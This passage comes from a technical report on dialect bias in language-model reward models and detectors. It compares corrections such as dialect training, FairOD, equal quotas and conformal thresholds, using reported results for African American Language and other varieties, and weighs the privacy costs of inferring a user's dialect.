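The remaining approach changes the reward model rather than its scores. A developer can translate existing comparisons into other varieties or collect new ones from people who speak them. Translated comparisons keep the original annotators' preferences, so they can train the model to process AAL but not to predict what AAL speakers prefer. New comparisons from AAL speakers can train it to do both.

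A result from Yang suggests that training in SAE alone will not be enough. Yang compared the gradients of matched texts in nine language models. A text's gradient determines how training on it changes the model's parameters. The gradients of the SAE and AAL versions of the same problem differed more than those of two unrelated SAE documents. What a model learns from an SAE text may therefore transfer poorly to AAL, even when the content is identical.

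Recent tests of dialect training have used chat models, not separate reward models. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) continued the pretraining of three language models on about 20 million tokens in 18 varieties of English. It then fine-tuned the models on standard instructions and trained them to prefer answers that Multi-VALUE had rewritten in Australian, Indian or Northern British English. The table shows the models' scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and on VALUE's AAL version of GLUE.

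| Model | SAE, before | AAL, before | SAE, after | AAL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 68.4 | 56.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 | 43.2 | 49.5 | 44.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 45.1 |

The gap between SAE and AAL narrowed in all three models, but every model became worse in SAE. Gemma also became worse in AAL, so its gap narrowed only because its SAE score fell further. A developer who looked only at the gap would count this as an improvement.

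The preference stage changed the AAL scores by at most 1.4 points. Painter and colleagues attribute most of the change on such tests to the earlier stages. Since developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, dialect comparisons added at the end may come too late to fix how the model processes a dialect.

Kou and colleagues found that only 0.81% of prompts in one of their models' training data triggered their detectors for dialect features. They retrained a 1-billion-parameter model with extra pairs in which an AAL or Singlish reply beat the same reply in standard English. Adding up to 20,000 pairs (14% of the data) did not measurably improve the model's match to its users' varieties on features absent from the added pairs. Adding 60,000 (33%) did, but the gain in one of the four training runs was about three times that in the others.

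As a side effect, the largest dose led the model to use dialect features with people who wrote in standard English. At that dose, its Singlish replies used the trained features at 1.07 to 9.47 times the user's own rate, while its AAL replies stayed below half the user's rate. A reward model trained on such one-sided pairs could likewise learn to reward dialect instead of penalizing it, and so mispredict different users.

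Kou and colleagues then built pairs in which the preferred answer used about as much dialect as the user, and the rejected answer used too little, too much, or any at all with a standard-English user. In the same small model, this increased matching without detectably increasing dialect use with standard-English users. To make a reward model neutral about dialect, a developer would probably also need pairs in which both answers are in the same variety and differ only in content.

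Mire and colleagues caution that collecting more data is "not a panacea". More data may improve users' experience in specific contexts, but racial biases from pretraining can persist covertly after preference training has hidden their overt signs. A reward model could therefore pass a test on matched AAL and SAE answers and still treat AAL speakers differently in ways the test does not measure. They also want AAL speakers to have decision-making power over how these systems use their language, and recruiting them as annotators does not by itself give them that power.

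### What each correction needs and fixes

The table compares how the corrections handle the two language problems that can cause a flag, misreading and penalty, and the real preference differences that a detector should keep.

| Correction | Knowledge of language needed | Misreading | Penalty | Real differences in preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | None about the user if applied to everyone | Fixed if the rewriter reads the dialect correctly | Removed | Loses wishes about dialect |
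| Likelihood ratio | None about the user, but a background model equally surprised by the dialect | Not fixed | Not fixed, since it corrects only text scores | Detects only those visible in the text |
| Regression | A dialect measure for every user | Lowers the average score but leaves wrong predictions | Removes the average effect | Loses those linked to dialect, unless the slope comes from matched pairs |
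| Concept erasure | Labelled texts to find the direction | Not fixed | Removes the linear part | Loses wishes about dialect, and others if the direction is badly estimated |
| Same-variety differences | The variety of each answer | Not fixed | Removes the uniform part | Loses wishes about dialect |
| Training on more varieties | Comparisons in those varieties | Can be reduced | Can be reduced | Covers more of them if speakers supply the comparisons |

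Of these methods, only regression requires an estimate, at scoring time, of how each user writes. For AAL, that estimate is close to a guess about the user's race. Mire and colleagues warn that models that understand AAL better could increase surveillance of already vulnerable people, and storing a dialect score for every user would make such surveillance easier. Rewriting every message avoids the need for this score, but the rewriter must understand AAL well enough to preserve what its speakers ask for.

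## Setting thresholds and deciding what a flag leads to

An operator with a corrected score still has to choose a threshold and decide what happens to users above it. The closest research on thresholds comes from fair outlier detection, which studies how to find unusual cases without flagging people merely for belonging to a small group.

### Why outlier detectors flag small groups

In *FAIROD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021) simulated a majority of 2,000 people and a minority of 400, with 5% true outliers in each group. One of the two features differed between the groups but gave no information about who was an outlier. A standard detector flagged 2.6% of the majority and 12.8% of the minority. In a related simulation, the gap in flag rates grew as the groups became more unequal in size.

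The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each data point into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. Its outlier score is the squared reconstruction error:

*s*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *G*(*x*)‖²

Here *G*(*x*) is the reconstruction. Training minimizes the total error over all points, so common patterns have the most influence. As an extreme case, suppose the network can reproduce only one value of a feature, and the feature is −1 for one group and +1 for the other. If the groups are the same size, the best value is 0 and everyone has an error of 1. If the first group is five times as large, the best value is −0.67, and the change in group sizes alone lowers the majority's error to 0.11 and raises the minority's to 2.78.

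Shekhar and colleagues also tested dialect directly, on about 4,000 tweets, a fifth of them in AAL. They treated abusive tweets, which made up 5% of each dialect, as the outliers. The standard detector flagged 3.7% of the mainstream tweets and 10.2% of the AAL tweets, so about 41% of the flagged tweets were in AAL. Its AUROC was 57 for mainstream tweets and 55 for AAL tweets, barely above the chance level of 50, so the flags had little to do with abuse in either dialect.

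Other detectors can err in the opposite direction, by missing users they should flag. *Fair Outlier Detection* (Deepak P and Abraham, 2020) examines a method that compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its nearest neighbours. If people in the same group tend to be close together, a member of a small group has fewer close neighbours and gets a higher outlier score. But if a small group forms a tight cluster of its own, its members have dense neighbourhoods and can escape detection. Such a detector might therefore miss poorly covered AAL writers whose messages resemble one another.

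*Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (Ding, Xi and Akoglu, 2024) tested four detectors on simulated data and found that all of them could treat groups unfairly, though under different conditions. Unequal group size was one cause, but groups can also differ naturally in how much their members vary or how many true outliers they contain. Collecting more data from a small group therefore may not make detection fair.

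### What FairOD equalizes

Shekhar and colleagues designed the detector FairOD to reduce this problem. They started from five criteria, some of which require knowing who the true outliers are.

| Criterion | Requirement | Needs true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Detection effectiveness | Flagged people are outliers more often than people chosen at random | Yes, to check it |
| Treatment parity | The decision does not use group membership | No |
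| Statistical parity | The detector flags the same share of each group | No |
| Group fidelity | The detector finds the same share of each group's true outliers | Yes |
| Base rate preservation | Outliers are as common among a group's flagged members as in the whole group | Yes |

They dropped base rate preservation because, if a detector flags every group at the same rate and does better than random selection, at least one group must have a higher share of outliers among its flagged members than in the group as a whole.

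FairOD minimizes a loss with three terms:

*L* = α *L*(reconstruction) + (1 − α) *L*(parity) + γ *L*(ranking)

The parity term is the absolute correlation between the score and group membership. The ranking term penalizes changes to how the standard detector ranks people within each group, since a detector could otherwise equalize flag rates by flagging people at random. Each person's group is needed for training but not for scoring new people.

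On the tweets, FairOD flagged 4.9% of the mainstream group and 5.3% of the AAL group, with an AUROC of 57 for both. So it spread the flags more evenly but did not make them much more informative. On credit-card data grouped by age, it did not equalize flag rates either. It flagged 4.7% of older customers and 6.6% of younger ones, compared with 4.5% and 6.4% for the standard detector.

### Four ways to set the threshold

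An operator can also leave the detector unchanged and choose a different rule for turning its scores into flags. A single threshold *t* flags every user whose score is above *t*. This rule requires no information about language variety, but it doesn't correct for any effect of language variety on the scores.

The operator could instead give each variety *k* its own threshold, using the language effect *L*ₖ measured on matched pairs:

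*t*ₖ = *t* + *L*ₖ

With the figures from the previous section, a threshold of 1.4 for SAE becomes 1.9 for AAL. Using these separate thresholds flags the same users as subtracting the language effect from the scores.

**Equal quotas** need no matched pairs. To flag the same fraction *b* of every variety, the operator ranks each variety's *n*ₖ users separately and flags the round(*b* *n*ₖ) with the highest scores. Shekhar and colleagues reject this simple method because it uses group membership in the decision, which they note is unlawful in many settings, such as employment. A separate threshold for each variety raises the same issue.

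Conformal methods set a threshold from a calibration sample so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a version called Mondrian conformal prediction, which compares each new case only with calibration cases from the same group. To apply it to false flags, an operator needs a sample of users in each variety whom the reward model is known to cover. With *n*ₖ such users and a target false-flag rate of α, the threshold is

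*t*ₖ = the ⌈(*n*ₖ + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th lowest score in the sample

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 covered AAL writers and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. A new covered AAL writer then has at most a 5% chance of a flag, whatever the distribution of scores, provided that the sample is representative of such users.

This guarantee is less useful for small groups. With fewer than 19 calibration users, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores, so the detector can flag nobody at a 5% target. With exactly 19, the threshold is the highest score in the sample. The false-flag rate is then 5% on average over possible samples, but there is a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that it exceeds 10% for the operator's particular sample.

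Dividing users by several traits soon produces such small groups. Five language varieties, four age ranges and three regions make 60 groups, so 1,200 calibration users would average 20 per group. *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (Zhou and Sesia, 2024) addresses this by looking for the trait that marks the group with the most errors and calibrating separately only for that trait.

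Measurements on other tasks confirm that separate calibration can make disparities worse. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), it widened the gap between subgroups by 1.3 percentage points for one type of model. The guarantee still held, but it applied to broader groups than the subgroups the study compared. In *Tilted Mondrian* (2026), Gao, Liu and colleagues also warn that large differences can remain inside a group whose overall error rate is correct. AAL writers from one region could therefore receive most of the false flags for AAL.

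### A routing study in four languages

*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) compared one ranking for everyone with equal quotas. It studied routing, in which a small language model answers every question first and a larger one takes over the least certain cases. Certainty was the difference between the probabilities of the small model's two most likely answers. The experiment used three model families (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2), three kinds of multiple-choice task and four languages, and sent half of all questions to the larger model.

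When all languages were ranked together, the gap in escalation rate between the most and least escalated languages ranged from 3.43 to 30.33 percentage points across settings. The table shows the escalation rates in the three settings with the largest gaps and the one with the smallest.

| Model and task | English | Bangla | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, reading comprehension | 28.3% | 55.3% | 58.7% | 57.7% |
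| Llama 3.2, reading comprehension | 41.9% | 67.7% | 42.6% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3, topic classification | 34.8% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3, topic classification | 52.0% | 48.5% | 49.0% | 50.5% |

Bangla and Urdu each had the highest rate in three of the nine combinations of model family and task, Hindi in two and English in one. English had the lowest rate in five. Because the ranking varied, a developer could not have corrected these gaps with a fixed adjustment for each language.

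Equal quotas removed the gaps by construction. Overall accuracy did not change significantly in seven of the nine settings. The other two settings both used Qwen3, and accuracy fell by 0.69 points in one and rose by 0.38 points in the other.

But the largest gap was partly justified. On reading comprehension, the small Qwen3 model answered 72% of the English questions correctly and 39% to 43% of those in the other languages, which left more errors to fix in those languages. Equal quotas moved some of the larger model's help to English, and accuracy in the worst-served language fell from 58.1% to 56.3%.

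The study used models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and questions with known answers, not users' preferences. Escalation also helped, because the larger model was more accurate on average in every setting. A detector's flag may help or burden a user, depending on what the operator does with it.

### Equal flag rates or equal error rates

Deepak P and Abraham defend equal flag rates with luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose. People do not choose their ethnicity, they argue, so every ethnic group should bear a proportional share of the inconvenience of being classed as outliers. This argument is most persuasive when a flag causes only inconvenience.

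Equal flag rates can, however, hide the fact that the reward model really does cover one group worse. In the earlier example, 10% of SAE writers and 30% of AAL writers are poorly covered. Covered users have an average score of 1.0 in SAE and 1.5 in AAL, poor coverage adds 0.6, and scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. The table compares the rules, with the SAE threshold held at 1.4.

| Rule | AAL threshold | Flag rate, SAE / AAL | Covered users flagged, SAE / AAL | Poorly covered users missed, SAE / AAL |
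|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1.40 | 16% / 74% | 9% / 63% | 25% / 1% |
| Equal quotas | 2.12 | 16% / 16% | 9% / 2% | 25% / 52% |
| Shifted by the language effect, or conformal at 9% | 1.90 | 16% / 29% | 9% / 9% | 25% / 25% |

Equal quotas miss about half of the poorly covered AAL writers, because the quota is smaller than the number who need a flag. If a flag leads to help, those writers go without it, even though their group needs it most. The rule in the last row equalizes both error rates but leaves the flag rates unequal, because coverage differs between the groups.

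The two methods in that row agree only because AAL changes nothing except the average score. If the standard deviation for AAL writers were 0.4, the shifted threshold would flag 16% of covered AAL writers and miss 31% of poorly covered ones. A conformal threshold would rise to 2.03 and keep false flags at 9%, but it would miss 43% of poorly covered AAL writers. One threshold per variety generally can't equalize both error rates across varieties, so an operator has to decide which error matters more.

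Equal error rates also require labels that most detectors lack. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fairness-aware Outlier Ensemble* that such measures do not apply when the true outliers are unknown, so they compare the groups' average scores instead. For a preference detector, that comparison would again mix the language effect with real differences in coverage.

The labels, which the four-group test also needs, show which users in each variety the reward model covers and which it covers poorly. Estimating a miss rate of 25% to within five percentage points takes about 290 poorly covered users in each variety. If 10% of SAE writers are poorly covered, the operator would have to test the preferences of about 2,900 SAE writers to find that many. Checking only flagged users would require less testing, but it would provide no information about the people the detector missed.

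With such labels, a threshold can also allow some gap between groups instead of requiring exact equality. *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025) searches for a threshold that keeps this gap within a chosen tolerance. This could avoid large changes in one error rate that would bring only a small gain in equality.

Equal error rates may not lead to equally good decisions. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) reports an experiment in which decision-makers received lists of possible answers. Calibrating the lists separately for each age group made the groups more equal in how often their lists contained the right answer. But the older group's lists grew from 2.9 to 4.3 answers on average, and decision accuracy for that group fell from 69.5% to 65.4%. An operator should therefore also check what happens to users after they are flagged.

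### The cost of knowing a user's variety

Separate thresholds require the operator to know which variety each user writes in, and mistakes can bring back the original problem. Suppose a classifier labels 20% of AAL writers as SAE writers. In the example, the detector would flag 63% of the covered users among them, raising the false-flag rate for all covered AAL writers from 9% to 20%. SAE writers mislabeled as AAL writers would get the higher threshold, and the detector would miss 84% of the poorly covered users among them.

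A conformal guarantee does not fix this if the operator uses the same classifier to form the calibration groups, because the guarantee then applies to the people whom the classifier labels as AAL writers, not to everyone who writes in AAL. Gao and colleagues' warning implies that the misclassified users could have a much higher error rate than the rest of their assigned group.

Many people also mix varieties. In the tweet experiment, Shekhar and colleagues kept only those that a classifier assigned to one dialect with a probability above 0.7, so we can learn little about mixed writing from their result. Suppose half of a covered user's messages are in AAL and the average score rises by half as much as it would if all of them were, to 1.25. This user would have a 31% chance of being flagged under the SAE threshold and a 2% chance under the AAL threshold.

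*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves guarantees for groups that do not overlap and extends the approach to groups that do. A simpler option is to count a writer who mixes varieties in both groups and flag them only if their score exceeds both groups' thresholds. This can't raise either group's false-flag rate, but it misses more of the poorly covered people who mix varieties.

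Labeling someone's writing as AAL is close to guessing their race, so consent matters too. Shekhar and colleagues inferred a trait they call "racial dialect", which the people who wrote the tweets had not supplied. Someone who asks an assistant about late fees has not agreed to such an inference either.

Asking people to state their variety gives them more control, but Ding and colleagues note that people may misreport their group because they fear disclosure or discrimination. An operator could instead measure the language effect with volunteers, correct the detector during development, and use one threshold for everyone. FairOD similarly needs group labels only in training, but its parity term pushes flag rates towards equality, so it can hide worse coverage, as quotas can.

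### Choosing an action

The right threshold also depends on the consequences of a flag. If a false flag costs *c*ꜰ and a missed user costs *c*ᴍ, an operator who wants to minimize the expected cost should flag a user when

P(poorly covered | score) > *c*ꜰ / (*c*ꜰ + *c*ᴍ)

If the action is a short question that does a tenth as much harm as a miss, the detector should flag anyone whose probability of being poorly covered is above 9%. If the action makes the user wait for a human reviewer and does four times as much harm as a miss, that probability should be above 80%. For SAE writers in the example, these limits correspond to a threshold of 1.28, which misses 15% of poorly covered users, and a threshold of 1.84, which misses 79%.

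Excluding flagged users from the preference data is hard to justify even when the flag is correct, because it removes the choices the reward model most needs to learn from. Giving flagged users less weight has the same effect, but more gradually.

The method by Cai and colleagues instead gives more weight to hard-to-learn users. It multiplies each user's loss *ℓ* by σ((*ℓ* − τ)/γ), where τ is a cutoff for hard users and γ sets how gradually the weight changes. With τ at 0.7 and γ at 0.5, a user with a loss of 1.2 gets a weight of 0.73 and one with a loss of 0.2 gets 0.27. In an experiment with PRISM, a dataset of conversations with individual users' preferences, this weighting raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new users only slightly, from 37.2% to 37.9%. The weighting could also amplify careless answers, so a developer would still need to check for spam.

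Another response to a flag is to adapt a personalized reward model to the user. A false flag then does little harm, because a well-covered user's choices should change the model only slightly. But the benefit of a correct flag may also be small. On PRISM, where each user had about six conversations, half of them available for adaptation, Cai and colleagues' best model correctly predicted 65.2% of new users' choices, compared with 64.2% for an ordinary reward model. With 50 comparisons per person on a dataset of summaries, the figures were 69.6% and 67.8%.

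Accuracy was about 38% for the worst-served tenth of users, partly because a short test will produce low accuracy for some users by chance. The result still suggests that adaptation from a few comparisons leaves some people poorly covered. Cai and colleagues did not test dialects, and adaptation could treat a user's reaction to an answer's wording as a preference about its content.

Direct questions avoid some of this ambiguity. The assistant could ask the tenant, "Do you want the law on late fees, or help talking to your landlord?" It should ask in a variety that the user reads easily, and speakers of that variety should check the wording. This would normally mean asking a Marathi speaker in Marathi, but it need not mean imitating AAL for an AAL speaker, since many prefer mainstream English from a chatbot in formal settings. The assistant could offer a choice and accept answers in any variety.

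### A second check before any consequence

An operator can use the answers to such questions as a second check and act only if they confirm the flag. The check must not depend on the wording that raised the first score, because a reward model that misreads AAL could make the same mistake twice. Fixed answer options let the operator compare a user's wishes with those of the original annotators without scoring any text. The annotators would have to answer the same questions, and bilingual or bidialectal volunteers could answer them in each variety to test whether the answers stay the same.

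In the earlier calculation, the detector wrongly flagged 2% of covered SAE writers and 15% of covered AAL writers. If a second check wrongly confirms 10% of these flags in both groups, 0.2% of covered SAE writers and 1.5% of covered AAL writers face a consequence. The ratio between the groups stays the same, but the number of AAL writers harmed falls by 90%. If the check also reacted to dialect and wrongly confirmed 60% of the flags on AAL writers, 9% of covered AAL writers would face a consequence.

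The check also screens out some of the users the detector is meant to find, because people may describe their wishes inaccurately or want something that none of the options mention. If the detector flags 75% of poorly covered users and the check confirms 80% of those flags, only 60% of poorly covered users get help.

The questions still take users' time and intrude on their privacy. Out of 1,000 covered users in each group, 20 SAE writers and 150 AAL writers would have to answer questions they did not need. At five questions each, the SAE writers would give 100 answers and the AAL writers 750. Users should therefore be able to skip the questions, and an operator should not treat a refusal as confirmation of the flag.
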